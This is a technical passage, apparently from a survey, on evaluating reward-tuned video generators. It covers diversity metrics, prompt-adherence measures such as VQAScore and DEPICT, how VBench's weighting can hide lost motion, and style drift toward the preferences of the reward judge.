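PickScore is also not a full VLM judge and can't assess motion, so the 57% fall may not carry over to a judge such as VideoReward. But the argument about small groups applies to any judge whose scores guide on-policy training.

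### Different encoders find different amounts of variety

Diversity scores from two encoders can differ on whether a model's videos have become more varied. In *Data-Forcing Distillation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to restore the diversity lost in DMD2, a method that distils a video generator into one with only four steps. They continue the distillation with guidance from a curated set of videos. On 140 prompts with eight clips each, they report higher diversity than DMD2 with both encoders, CLIP (0.128, up from 0.120) and DINO (0.205, up from 0.190).

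Tang and colleagues tested the released models on 320 other prompts, also with eight clips each. CLIP diversity was again higher than with DMD2, by 0.0084 (95% confidence interval 0.0047 to 0.0116), but DINO diversity differed by only −0.0016 (−0.0090 to 0.0059). The two tests may disagree on DINO because they used different prompts and because Chen and colleagues averaged results from two models, one trained on animation and one on mixed styles. Within the second test, though, whether a researcher reported a gain would have depended on which of the two measures they used.

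CLIP's features tend to emphasise what a caption might mention, whereas DINO's may respond more to appearance and layout. Neither directly measures camera movement. Chen and colleagues estimated the camera's path in each clip and found that their method doubled a measure of variety in the camera's final position, from 9.1 to 18.5, a much larger change than either image encoder showed. The slower original model scored 30.6.

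A video encoder can take the order of frames into account. In *SparkDiffusion*, a study of faster video generation, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, which belong to the same families as the encoders described for JEDi and FVD. Their protocol comes from *Parallel Decoding Distillation for Fast Image and Video Generation* (2026). For each of 1,000 prompts, they generate five clips with different seeds, encode each clip as a whole and average the ten pairwise distances. They report both cosine and straight-line distance.

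Measured by cosine distance, the fast generator kept 70% of the original's diversity with V-JEPA 2 and 56% with VideoMAE V2. Measured by straight-line distance, it kept 85% and 87%, respectively. Part of this gap comes from the distance formulas. For vectors of length one, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, so a 15% fall in straight-line distance becomes a 28% fall in cosine distance. Percentages from different distance formulas therefore aren't comparable, although all four measures ranked the tested generators in the same order.

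Absolute values are also hard to compare across papers. The undistilled, untuned Wan2.1-1.3B has a DINO diversity of 0.202 in Kim and colleagues' test, 0.301 in Chen and colleagues' and 0.500 in Tang and colleagues'. The tests used different prompts and generation settings, and at least two of them used different versions of DINO. Evaluators therefore need to measure the base and tuned models together with the same procedure. A sensible minimum would be a video encoder plus an image encoder unrelated to the training judge (so not CLIP if the judge is PickScore).

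### The diversity dimension of VBench-2.0

*VBench-2.0* (2025) scores video generators on 18 dimensions, including diversity. The diversity measure uses 20 videos per prompt, which give 190 possible pairs, and assesses style and content separately with features from an image network.

The benchmark measures style by calculating a Gram matrix for each frame. Each channel in a network layer responds to some visual pattern across the picture. The Gram matrix records how strongly every two channels respond together, summed over all positions, so it keeps information about colours and textures but not about where they occur. The style score is the average difference between these matrices over pairs of clips.

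For content, the benchmark takes the average absolute difference between features from a deeper layer of VGG19, an older image-recognition network. These features keep their positions, so the same dog on the left of one clip and on the right of another counts as different content. The final score combines style and content using a weighting factor of 1,000, taken from style-transfer research. If tuning made every clip golden but left the layouts varied, the separate style and content scores would describe the change better than the combined score.

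These calculations compare frames, so two clips that differ mainly in the timing of an action could still score as similar. They also compare only clips generated from the same prompt, so they don't detect a style shared across prompts.

Diversity is also awkward to use as a training signal. *GigaVideo-1* (2025) tunes a video generator with automatic feedback on the other 17 dimensions but leaves out diversity because a single video can't show it. Tuning only on scores for single clips doesn't directly reward a generator for keeping its variety.

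### When higher diversity does not mean better variety

A broken clip usually looks different from the others, so it raises the average distance between clips. Suppose seven clips of a harbour are all 0.1 apart, and an eighth is visual noise, 0.8 from each of them. The average over the 28 pairs is 0.275, nearly three times the average for the seven usable clips. Clips that ignore the prompt have the same effect. If tuning repairs these failures, seed diversity will fall even though users have lost nothing of value.

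*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), a study of image generators, measures two problems separately: semantic collapse, in which the picture's content becomes unrecognisable, and diversity collapse, in which different seeds give similar pictures. An evaluator who measured only diversity could mistake semantic collapse for an improvement.

Some of the extra variety in Kim and colleagues' image experiments may have come from pictures without the right objects. They used GenEval, a reward for whether the requested objects appear in the picture. In their main setting, the base model started three-quarters of the images in the training groups, and DINOv3 diversity was 0.087. When the base model started every image, diversity rose to 0.238, but the GenEval score fell from above 0.81 to 0.59.

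One solution is to remove broken and off-prompt clips before measuring diversity, and report how many clips each model lost. People who don't know which model made each clip, or a judge that took no part in training, should decide which clips to remove. Another option is to weight the clips by quality. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) extends the Vendi score to include a quality score for each item. Kim and colleagues calculate an average distance that gives high-reward clips more weight, so that effectively about a quarter of each set counts. If the weights come from the training judge, though, the result will largely ignore variety among clips that the judge wrongly scores low.

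Clips can also vary less when the prompt is more detailed. "A harbour" leaves open the weather, boats and viewpoint, all of which a longer prompt could specify. A diversity test made up of long prompts could therefore miss a severe narrowing on short ones. Diversity also depends on the subject. In Tang and colleagues' test, the original Wan2.1 averaged 0.59 for architecture and 0.42 for animals. Breaking down the results by prompt length and subject shows whether one group of prompts accounts for the change.

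Better prompt adherence can also reduce diversity. If the prompt is "a red car" and the base model sometimes makes the car blue, a tuned model that always makes it red will produce less varied clips. A loss of variety in properties that the prompt leaves open is stronger evidence of unwanted narrowing.

Prompt rewriting complicates the test further. If a rewriter always expands "a harbour" into the same description of a sunny fishing port, users will see less variety from the same generator. If it writes a new description each time, it can hide a loss of variety in the generator. Evaluators can measure the whole system from the user's original prompt, then keep the rewritten prompt constant across seeds to measure the generator alone.

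### How many seeds and prompts are enough?

A few seeds give a noisy estimate of how much a model's videos vary for any one prompt. Suppose a model shows a harbour in golden light half the time and in grey light the other half. With two seeds, there is a 50% chance that both clips have the same light, which would wrongly suggest that the light never varies. With eight seeds, the chance that all the clips match is below 1%. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, so a few seeds per prompt can be enough to compare two models, but not to describe how either handles a particular prompt.

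The pairs of clips are not independent observations, because one unusual clip affects every pair that contains it. Evaluators therefore calculate confidence intervals by resampling prompts, a procedure called the bootstrap:

1. For each prompt, subtract the base model's diversity from the tuned model's.
2. Draw as many prompts as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
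3. Average the differences for the drawn prompts.
4. Repeat the draw thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Tang and colleagues calculate their intervals with this kind of resampling. Their own method, ReSeed, adds a small correction to the first step of the DMD2 generator. It raised DINO diversity by 0.092 (interval 0.080 to 0.102), from 0.337 to 0.429, and diversity improved for 273 of the 320 prompts. But a score for how well the clips matched their prompts fell by about 2%, and a score for the technical quality of the frames fell by about 3%. The researchers warn that greater distances between features do not by themselves show better coverage of content that fits the prompt.

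Other things being equal, a test with 48 prompts has an interval about 2.6 times as wide as one with 320. The extra width matters little for a fall of more than half, as in the RefMix video experiment, but much more for a difference of a few per cent.

Resampling prompts does not capture every source of chance. Tang and colleagues' video test used the same eight starting noises for all prompts, so an unusual set of noises could affect the whole result. The interval also describes only one trained model. Another training run with the same judge and settings could narrow the output by a different amount, and evaluators can estimate that variation only by repeating the training.

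## Does the video still show what the prompt asked for?

Prompt-adherence measures compare each clip with its own prompt, so they can show whether the tuned model still follows instructions. Distances and diversity scores can't, because they compare clips only with other clips. Even a single clip can reveal that optimising for the judge's score has displaced something the user asked for. Most adherence measures come from research on still images. To use them on video, evaluators average the score over frames or switch to a model that processes several frames together.

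### Similarity between text and picture

The simplest measure is CLIPScore. CLIP converts the prompt and an image into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. For a video, evaluators average the cosine over the frames. ViCLIP, a related network, encodes the video as a whole, so movement can in principle affect the score.

A single cosine similarity captures little of a sentence's structure. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP can treat a prompt as a "bag of words" and confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. Averaging over frames also discards their order. *TC-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for changes that unfold during a clip, reports that videos that completed the requested change often scored low on frame-averaged CLIP similarity.

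### Asking a VLM whether the picture matches

Lin and colleagues replace the cosine with a question. Their measure, VQAScore, puts the prompt t into a fixed template ("Does this figure show 't'? Please answer yes or no"), gives it to a VLM with the image i, and takes the probability of one answer:

VQAScore(i, t) = P("Yes" | i, question about t).

They use the probability instead of the written answer because VLMs tend to answer yes. In one of their tests, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was no.

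Winoground, an image benchmark, tests whether a measure can match two pictures to two captions that contain the same words in a different order. VQAScore made every match correctly in 46.0% of cases, compared with 7.8% for CLIPScore and 85.5% for people. On generated videos, VQAScore ranked 66.5% of pairs in the same order as human ratings, and CLIPScore 59.9%. The video score is an average over frames, and four frames worked almost as well as 36. Using four saves computing time, but such widely spaced frames show almost nothing about whether the camera shook. Evaluators can also ask a model that accepts video whether the video shows what the prompt asked for, as *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) does.

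### Splitting the prompt into questions

A single probability doesn't show which part of the prompt the clip missed. TIFA, an earlier method for images, checks the parts separately. As *Towards A Better Metric for Text-to-Video Generation* (2024) describes it, GPT-3 writes questions about properties such as colour and shape, and a question-answering model answers them from the picture. The score is the share of answers that match those the prompt implies. Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) breaks the prompt into small units of meaning, such as an object or one of its attributes, and turns each into a question whose expected answer is yes. A graph records which questions depend on others, since a question about a bus's colour makes sense only if there is a bus.

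*ETVA* (2025) extends the method to video, with questions in ten categories that include action, physics and camera. A language model supplies relevant background knowledge, such as physical laws, and a video-language model then reasons through each question before answering. The scores correlated with human judgements at 0.58, compared with 0.31 for earlier measures.

*FVScore* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2026) adds rules about time. It estimates, frame by frame, how confident a model is that each statement in the prompt holds. It averages these values if the statement should hold throughout the clip, and takes the highest if the statement describes something that should happen at some point. Because of the averaging, "the bus stop is empty" still scores about 0.75 when a passenger is there for the last quarter of the clip. Do and colleagues report that their text-alignment scores correlate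 with human ratings up to 17% better than those of existing evaluators.

### A worked example

Given the prompt "a handheld shot of an empty bus stop on a grey morning", the tuned model might return a steady clip of a sunlit bus stop where a passenger sits smiling.

| Question | Expected answer | Answer for this clip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a bus stop? | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Is the bus stop empty? | Yes | No | Fail |
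| Could it be morning? | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Is the light grey? | Yes | No | Fail |
| Does the camera move as if someone were holding it? | Yes | No | Fail |

The clip scores 2 out of 5, or 0.4. A judge that favours warm light, smooth camera work and pleasant faces would have rewarded all three failures.

The total depends on which questions the language model writes. Adding "Is there a road?" and "Is the scene outdoors?" would probably raise the same clip's score to 4 out of 7, about 0.57. To look for drift, evaluators should compare the two models question by question. If nearly all clips from both models contain a bus stop but the share with grey light falls from 80% to 45%, an average over many questions could hide most of the fall. The camera question also needs closely spaced frames, so a VLM that is given only a few can't answer it. Evaluators can use the optical-flow measure of camera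 movement described earlier instead.

The word "empty" causes another problem. If the language model writes "Is anyone waiting at the bus stop?", the right answer is no. DSG and several later methods expect yes every time, so they would give the clip credit for its passenger. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, call this the fixed-YES assumption. Their remedy is to ask the VLM each question twice, once with the picture and once with only the prompt. If p is the probability of yes from the picture, q is the probability of yes from the prompt alone, and yes and no are the only possible answers, the question's score is

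a = p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For the smiling passenger, p might be 0.95 and q 0.03. The score is then about 0.08, whereas the fixed-YES rule would give 0.95. DEPICT weights each question by |2q − 1|, which is large when the prompt makes the answer clear. It then averages the weighted result with VQAScore.

### How well the measures agree with people

Ramos and colleagues compared these measures on images. The table shows some of their results. The first two columns of figures are Spearman correlations with people's ratings on two public datasets, where 1 means the measure ranks the images as people do and 0 means no relation. The last column shows accuracy on captions with a negation. DSG, Soft-TIFA, VQAScore and DEPICT all used the same VLM, Qwen3.5-27B. Soft-TIFA scores each question by the VLM's probability of answering yes.

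| Measure | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | Negated captions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.17 | 0.30 | not reported |
| PickScore | 0.35 | 0.43 | not reported |
| DSG | 0.55 | 0.67 | 34.7 |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.55 | 0.76 | 19.1 |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.74 | 84.7 |
| DEPICT | 0.72 | 0.78 | 86.9 |

The choice of VLM mattered more than the choice between the two best formulas. VQAScore's correlation on GenAI-Bench rose from 0.55 with its original 2024 model to 0.70 with the newer one. DEPICT's correlation was only 0.02 higher than that. On TIFA160, DEPICT's lead over the next best measure was within sampling error.

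Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) compare measures for video in more detail in *T2V-CompBench*. Their benchmark has 1,400 prompts in seven categories, most of which combine two objects with separate attributes, actions or positions. They tested a range of measures against human ratings and chose the best one for each category.

| Category | CLIPScore | ViCLIP | Best measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attributes ("a blue car", "a white fence") | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
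| Changing attributes (a green leaf turns brown) | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Spatial relationships | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Direction of movement | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Actions | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Interactions | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Number of objects | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

For attributes that change during the video, CLIPScore and ViCLIP were no better than chance. The best measure for these attributes used a language model to extract the starting and final states from the prompt, then had a VLM compare every frame with both. An object detector did best on object positions and counts. For the direction of movement, the best measure tracked points on the object and subtracted the movement of the background, so that a panning camera would not count as a moving object.

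The correlations in the last column are probably a little too high, because Sun and colleagues picked each winner using the same 90 to 101 videos from which they calculated its correlation. The benchmark is also of little use for measuring style drift, because none of the seven categories tests framing or camera movement, and light matters only where it changes during the clip.

Newer VLMs answer simple questions about video well. *VTR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for written text in generated video, compared Qwen3.8-27B with the majority view of three people on 2,000 yes-or-no judgements about 100 videos, and the two agreed on 92.15%. But raw agreement can make a checker look better than it is. If nine in ten correct answers are yes, a checker that always answers yes is right 90% of the time.

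Splitting a judgement into parts seems to help on some tasks but not others. Asking one question about the whole prompt beat DSG on both image datasets above. But for videos with several shots, *MSAVBench* (2026) found that combining specialised tools with criteria written for each video raised the correlation with experts on narrative and layout by 0.25 to 0.38 over a VLM's direct scores.

### Prompts that go against the judge's taste

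Ordinary test prompts can miss drift because they often ask for things the judge already scores highly, such as a sunset. The prompts that best reveal drift ask for things the judge scores low, such as dull light, motion blur, plain faces or amateur framing. Mannering and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they asked for an unattractive face and noise optimisation turned it into an attractive one.

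The base model may also do badly on prompts for dull light, so evaluators need to test both models on prompts that differ only in lighting, such as "a bus stop in flat grey light" and "a bus stop in warm sunlight". Suppose the base model follows the grey prompt in 70% of clips and the sunny one in 75%, while the tuned model follows them in 40% and 90%. A general change in the ability to follow prompts would probably move both figures in the same direction. A fall of 30 points on the grey prompt and a rise of 15 on the sunny one suggest that tuning has biased the model towards sunlight.

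Evaluators can audit the training judge to list the properties it scores low. Judges may differ on camera movement, with one giving higher scores to lively motion and another to the sharp frames of a static shot, so evaluators could request both a locked-off camera and a shaky one.

### Reward models and deliberately ugly pictures

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, ran such a test on still images. For each of 300 captions from the COCO dataset, they randomly chose two to four of 12 aesthetic dimensions, including lighting, colour and detail. They took the description of a bad rating for each chosen dimension from the labelling guidelines of VisionReward, a reward model. They then used a large VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, to combine the caption and these descriptions into a new prompt for an image with those flaws. Each of ten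 generators made one image from the original caption and one from the new prompt.

Guo and colleagues used the same VLM to label which of the two images better followed the new prompt. Its ratings agreed closely with people's (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then gave each reward model the new prompt with both images and checked whether it gave the higher score to the image the VLM had picked.

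BLIP, an image–text model with no training on human preferences, was right for 96.5% of the pairs, and CLIP for 91.3%. PickScore reached 85.1%, ImageReward 76.2% and HPSv2.1 56.5%. HPSv3 was right for 38.1%, so it usually scored the clean picture higher even though the prompt had asked for the flawed one. BLIP and CLIP's high scores suggest that the prompts were not too hard to understand and that preference training introduced the bias. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the flawed picture was the right answer in roughly 90% or more of the pairs, so these percentages mostly measure how often each model scored the flawed picture higher when the prompt asked for it.

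In another test, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and used an image editor to change only the expression, making it angry, fearful or sad. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 chose the angry version 19% of the time, while BLIP chose it 96% of the time.

Generators tuned for aesthetics showed the same tendency to different degrees. DanceFlux is a version of the image generator Flux Dev tuned with GRPO against HPSv2.1 and CLIP. For about 64% of the prompts, its image showed the requested flaws no better than the image it made from the plain caption, even though the reward included CLIP to encourage adherence to the prompt. DanceFlux also rendered anger less clearly than Flux Dev (0.27 against 0.51 on BLIP's scale from 0 to 1) and happiness more clearly (0.61 against 0.50), a shift similar to the unrequested smile at the bus stop.

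Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned against PickScore gave a milder result. When the prompt asked for flaws, its pictures scored far higher on HPSv3 than the base model's (10.7 against 6.5), which suggests they looked more polished. But a McNemar test found no significant drop in how often they followed the prompt (p = 0.57). A pass-or-fail test can therefore miss a shift that shows up in a graded score.

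Guo and colleagues tested whether the bias also applied to real photographs, using AVA, a collection from photography websites where blur or grain is usually deliberate. An automated search and a VLM filter left 2,928 photographs with an unconventional look. For each photograph, the VLM wrote one caption that included the style and one that described only the content, and a generator made a clean picture from the content-only caption. HPSv3 scored the photograph and the clean picture against the caption that included the style. The clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. For imitations of degraded film, the gap was 13.2 points.

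These pairs differ in more than the requested style, because one picture is a photograph and the other is a generated image. Part of the gap may reflect a preference for the smooth finish of generated images. Comparing ordinary photographs with generated versions of them would show how large that part is.

### When most users want polish

One objection is that these "styles" are technical faults, and that developers reasonably aim for the polished look most people want. Guo and colleagues reply that, of their dimensions, only low clarity might count as a fault, and that photographers use even that on purpose to convey movement or emotion. They accept that a generator may follow common taste by default, but argue that it should still produce something else when a user explicitly asks for it.

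The study's figures also suggest that a generator can score well on ordinary captions and still produce flaws when asked. Nano Banana, a closed model from Google, averaged about 12.1 on HPSv3 for ordinary captions, close to Flux Dev's 12.2. When the prompt asked for flaws, Nano Banana's score fell to 2.7, while Flux Dev's fell only to 9.1.

Prompts that ask for dull light may be rare, but a failure on them still shows that the judge's preference can override what the prompt asked for.

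### Details the prompt leaves open

Adherence tests check whether a clip shows what the prompt states, so they can miss a loss of variety. Suppose the tuned model makes fifty clips for the bus-stop prompt, all of them grey, empty and handheld, and each scores 5 out of 5. Every clip also has the same glass shelter, wet road and row of brick houses, whereas the base model's clips included country lanes, snow and wooden shelters.

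Adding more questions to the same test would not necessarily help. The prompt doesn't specify the shelter's material, so for "Is the shelter made of glass?" q is near 0.5 and DEPICT's weight |2q − 1| is near zero. That is correct for a measure of adherence, but it almost eliminates the influence of the questions that would reveal this drift. Do and colleagues' method adds requirements that the prompt leaves unstated, but these concern physics, consistency within the clip and matching sound, not how often a glass shelter should appear. Evaluators therefore still need the paired counts described earlier.

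Prompt adherence and content drift may rise together in video generators. T2V-Turbo-V2, distilled from VideoCrafter2 with several training signals, beat VideoCrafter2 in six of Sun and colleagues' seven categories. The earlier T2V-Turbo showed a larger share of men than VideoCrafter2 for prompts that did not mention gender. This evidence is only suggestive because the two results come from different versions of T2V-Turbo.

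### When the checker shares the judge's errors

A checker from the same model family as the training judge may make the same mistakes, and the video generator may already have been tuned to exploit them. VideoReward, for instance, builds on Qwen2-VL, and several of the checkers above use later Qwen models.

Suppose that for a grey-morning prompt, 80% of the base model's clips are grey, 18% are sunny and the judge correctly identifies them, and 2% have a sunlit haze that the judge misclassifies as grey. The hazy clips gain a point for their attractive light, and the obviously sunny ones lose a point overall because they contradict the prompt. With β at 0.5, the ideal tuning formula raises the hazy share from 2% to about 15% and cuts the obviously sunny share from 18% to under 3%. A checker that misclassifies the same clips would show adherence rising from 82% to 97%, although true adherence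 rose only from 80% to 82%.

Even a checker from another model family can share a general bias with the judge, such as the higher adherence scores that Hwang and colleagues found for brightened images. Calibrating on human ratings can introduce a similar problem. The method from Do and colleagues ignores violations that viewers seem not to mind, which it identifies partly from failures in highly rated videos. If viewers rate sunny clips highly even when the prompt asked for grey light, the method could learn to ignore that failure.

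Using a different VLM as the checker gives some protection. *MSBench* (2026), a benchmark for videos with several shots, rescored four of its measures with a VLM from a different family. The ranking of its 14 systems hardly changed, though scores for single videos varied more, especially for physical plausibility. But a stable ranking of separate systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between a base model and a version tuned against one of those VLMs. As with the attribute labels, blinded human checks on both models' clips can show whether the checker's errors favour the tuned model.

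## What do scores split by dimension, such as VBench, reveal and miss?

A clip can match its prompt and still flicker, freeze or change its subject halfway through. Benchmarks that score each such property separately show which properties improved after tuning and which got worse. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) divides video quality into 16 dimensions, each with its own automatic score and a set of about 100 prompts. Papers on tuned generators often quote a single VBench total, which can rise while one of the 16 scores falls sharply.

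### How VBench calculates its scores

Seven dimensions describe the quality of the video and ignore the prompt. The other nine describe how well the clip matches the prompt.

| Tool | Dimensions | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity between frames | Subject consistency (DINO), background consistency (CLIP) | How closely each frame resembles the first frame and the one before it |
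| Pixel comparison | Temporal flickering, motion smoothness | Differences between neighbouring frames of still scenes; errors in reconstructing removed frames |
| Optical flow | Dynamic degree | Share of clips with visible movement |
| Quality predictors | Aesthetic quality, imaging quality | Average predicted rating of single frames |
| Detectors, taggers and classifiers | Object class, multiple objects, colour, spatial relationship, scene, human action | How often the requested item appears |
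| Similarity to text | Appearance style (CLIP), temporal style and overall consistency (ViCLIP) | Cosine between the text's vector and the frames' or video's vector |

Subject consistency for a clip of T frames is

S = 1/(T − 1) · Σ_{t=2}^{T} ½(d_1·d_t + d_{t−1}·d_t),

where d_t is the DINO vector of frame t, scaled to length one. If the clip is frozen, all the vectors are identical and the score is 1, the maximum. A cow that walks and turns its head will score lower than a still picture of a cow.

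The motion smoothness score also favours still clips. VBench removes every second frame, has an interpolation network predict the missing frames from their neighbours, and compares the predictions with the originals. Frames are easiest to predict when nothing moves. To measure flickering, VBench uses prompts that request a static scene and discards clips in which it detects motion, so ordinary movement does not count as flicker.

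Huang and colleagues added dynamic degree because some models produced static clips even when the prompt described movement, and this gave those models an advantage on the other temporal scores. A clip counts as moving if the average of the largest 5% of optical-flow movements between its frames exceeds a threshold. The score is the share of moving clips, so it would not change if tuning halved every movement but left every moving clip above the threshold.

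Two networks rate individual frames. The LAION aesthetic predictor estimates how attractive people would find a frame, including its layout and colours. MUSIQ, trained here on ratings of smartphone photographs, gives lower scores for blur, noise and over-exposure.

### From sixteen scores to one total

VBench's public scoring code combines the dimensions in three steps. It first rescales each score between a fixed minimum and maximum. For motion smoothness, for example, 70.60 becomes 0 and 99.75 becomes 100. It then averages the seven quality dimensions into a quality score Q, with half weight for dynamic degree, and the nine prompt-related dimensions into a semantic score S. Finally, it calculates

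total = (4Q + S)/5.

The rescaling makes some dimensions count far more than others. One point of motion smoothness becomes 3.4 points, while one point of dynamic degree stays one point and is then given half weight. A one-point gain in smoothness therefore offsets a fall of almost seven points in dynamic degree.

### Trading motion for consistency

The four generators in the original VBench tests showed this trade-off. VideoCrafter produced movement in 89.72% of its clips but had the lowest subject consistency (86.24) and smoothness (91.79). CogVideo produced movement in only 42.22% and had the highest scores on both (92.19 and 96.47). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of motion, because the models differ in many other ways, but the formulas show why stillness raises both scores.

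The next table uses invented scores to show how this could affect a tuned model's total. The last column gives the change in each score after rescaling and weighting.

| Dimension (invented scores) | Base model | Tuned model | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 94 | 97 | +3.5 |
| Background consistency | 95 | 97 | +2.7 |
| Temporal flickering | 98 | 99 | +2.7 |
| Motion smoothness | 97 | 99 | +6.9 |
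| Dynamic degree | 60 | 40 | −10.0 |
| Aesthetic quality | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Imaging quality | 65 | 65 | 0 |

The changes add up to +5.8. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 6.5, gives a rise of 0.9 points in the quality score. If the semantic score stays the same, the total rises by 0.7 points, although a third of the clips that used to move are now still.

### Judges that reward still clips

The static clips from LongCat-Video mentioned earlier appeared when its developers optimised for HPSv3 alone, according to Meituan's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025). HPSv3 rates still images, so it doesn't reward movement between frames. The report shows sample frames but gives no dynamic-degree scores, so the amount of motion lost is unknown.

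Meituan countered it by combining four rewards with equal weights. Two use HPSv3, one for general picture quality and one for the match with the caption. The other two are versions of VideoReward, fine-tuned on Meituan's own annotations to judge motion and text alignment. The motion reward favoured particular colours, so Meituan trained and ran it on greyscale video. Its validation error then began to rise later in training than with colour video, a sign of less overfitting.

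Greyscale prevents the motion reward from encouraging a colour shift, but the other three rewards still receive colour frames. The developers also changed the GRPO calculation so that weak preferences have less influence. They divide each group's scores by the largest standard deviation among all the groups in the batch, instead of by the group's own.

In *McSc*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) addressed the same bias in preference pairs. They found a strong negative correlation between motion and visual quality in their preference scores, so the winning clip in a pair often moves less than the losing one. The table shows some of their VBench results for VideoCrafter2 before tuning and after tuning with either VideoDPO or their own method.

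| Model | Dynamic degree | Motion smoothness | Subject consistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.50 | 97.73 | 96.85 | 80.44 |
| VideoDPO | 32.64 | 92.18 | 95.69 | 81.93 |
| McSc | 43.26 | 97.88 | 97.24 | 83.97 |

VideoDPO raised the total VBench score by 1.5 points, but dynamic degree fell by almost 10. Smoothness and subject consistency, which usually rise when motion falls, fell as well. About half of the rise in the total came from the semantic score, which went from 73.43 to 77.38, and the rest came from the quality score, which went from 82.20 to 83.07.

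With the standard weights, the three drops in the table should have lowered the quality score by about 3.9 points. The four quality dimensions missing from the table must therefore have gained about 31 rescaled points in total. Flickering and background consistency usually score close to their maximum, so most of that gain would have to come from aesthetic and imaging quality. The gain is so large that the published figures may contain an error.

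McSc changes how much the generator learns from each clip in a pair. The weights are

w_win = 0.5 + σ(Δ_object + Δ_camera) and w_lose = 2 − w_win,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and each Δ is the winner's motion score minus the loser's. If both clips move equally, both weights are 1. If the winner's combined motion score is two points lower, the weights are 0.62 and 1.38, so the generator learns less from the still winner. But it also moves away more strongly from the livelier loser, which works against the correction.

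Dynamic degree was much higher with McSc than with VideoDPO. The two methods also used different judges to label the pairs, so the weights may not account for the whole difference. With McSc, correcting only for object motion gave a dynamic degree of 40.57, and correcting only for camera motion gave 38.65. The percentages in VBench's original results imply 360 clips per model. With that many clips, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 3.6 points, so chance could explain much of the gap between the three versions of McSc, but it is less likely to explain the fall with VideoDPO.

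### Several rewards can still hide a loss

Adding up rewards for different properties doesn't ensure that every property improves. In *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a motion reward that encourages flicker or camera shake, because both register as movement. They also describe generators that raise the text-alignment score by including superficial cues from the prompt in implausible scenes.

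In one test, the smaller version of Wan2.1 was trained using DanceGRPO with a fixed sum of VideoReward's three scores. Text alignment rose from −1.914 to −1.172 and motion quality from 0.291 to 0.302, but visual quality fell from 3.448 to 3.412. The average of the three scores still rose by 0.24 points, mainly because text alignment improved. The result illustrates how a rising average can hide a falling score, but it is weak evidence that the training reduced visual quality, because the fall is small and has no published confidence interval.

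In another comparison, tuning the same generator with DanceGRPO and VideoReward barely changed VBench's total score, which fell from 79.58 to 79.46. But the score for spatial relationships fell from 68.08 to 62.89, and the score for producing the requested scene rose from 22.38 to 25.79.

The proposed remedy, TaRoS, adjusts each reward's weight for each group of clips, based on whether the reward's average score has reached a threshold and how widely its scores vary within the group. A reward that gives nearly every clip the same score provides little information about which clip is better, so its weight tends to fall. With TaRoS, all three VideoReward scores rose above the base model's, including visual quality (3.501), but VideoReward was also the training judge. The score from the aesthetic predictor, which was not used as a judge in training, rose much less, from 5.224 to 5.252 on a 10-point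 scale.

A model tuned with TaRoS can still get a higher total score while getting worse on one dimension. When Li and colleagues used TaRoS to tune the larger Wan2.1, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL as the judge, the VBench total rose from 81.46 to 82.09, but aesthetic quality fell from 65.33 to 60.68. Imaging quality rose by less than a point, so the increase in the overall quality score must have come from the five temporal dimensions. The published table omits all five, so readers cannot tell whether the gain came from better motion or less motion.

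### What VBench-2.0 adds

VBench-2.0 groups its 18 dimensions into five categories. Human fidelity covers anatomy, clothing and identity. Controllability includes camera movement, the order of actions and complex plots. Physics includes mechanics, changes of state and the behaviour of materials. Commonsense covers whether movements make sense and whether objects persist. Creativity covers composition and the diversity measure described earlier.

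Many of these dimensions rely on a VLM. For most of physics and much of controllability, for example, the VLM either answers questions about the clip or describes it, and a language model then compares the description with the prompt. Other dimensions use specialised tools, such as point tracking for camera movement, face recognition for identity and detectors for deformed bodies.

The totals in Meituan's results are simple averages of the five category scores, so models with similar totals can have very different strengths. Vidu Q1 scored 62.70 overall and LongCat-Video 62.11. Vidu Q1 led by almost 12 points on physics (71.63 against 59.92), while LongCat-Video led by almost 7 on controllability (44.79 against 38.13).

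If the training judge is also a VLM, the VLM that scores these dimensions may share its errors, especially about the order of events, which the judges in IsoVRBench often missed. Shared errors would be less likely to affect a gain in camera movement measured by point tracking than a gain in motion plausibility measured by a VLM's answers.

### Style drift that counts as improvement

Suppose the prompt asks for a harbour on an overcast morning and the tuned model adds golden light. The aesthetic score may rise, because the predictor rates the frame without the prompt, and the nine prompt-related scores may not fall. The colour dimension checks the colour of a named object, and appearance style covers requested styles such as Van Gogh or black and white. The overall consistency score might fall because of the wrong light, but a single similarity value for the whole prompt is a weak test of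 one detail.

Optimisation against HPSv2 or PickScore makes this more likely, because the LAION predictor, like them, is a model of human taste built on CLIP. MUSIQ also gives higher scores to technically clean frames, so if a prompt asks for grainy, blurred footage, a tuned model that produces clean footage instead may score higher on imaging quality than a base model that follows the prompt.

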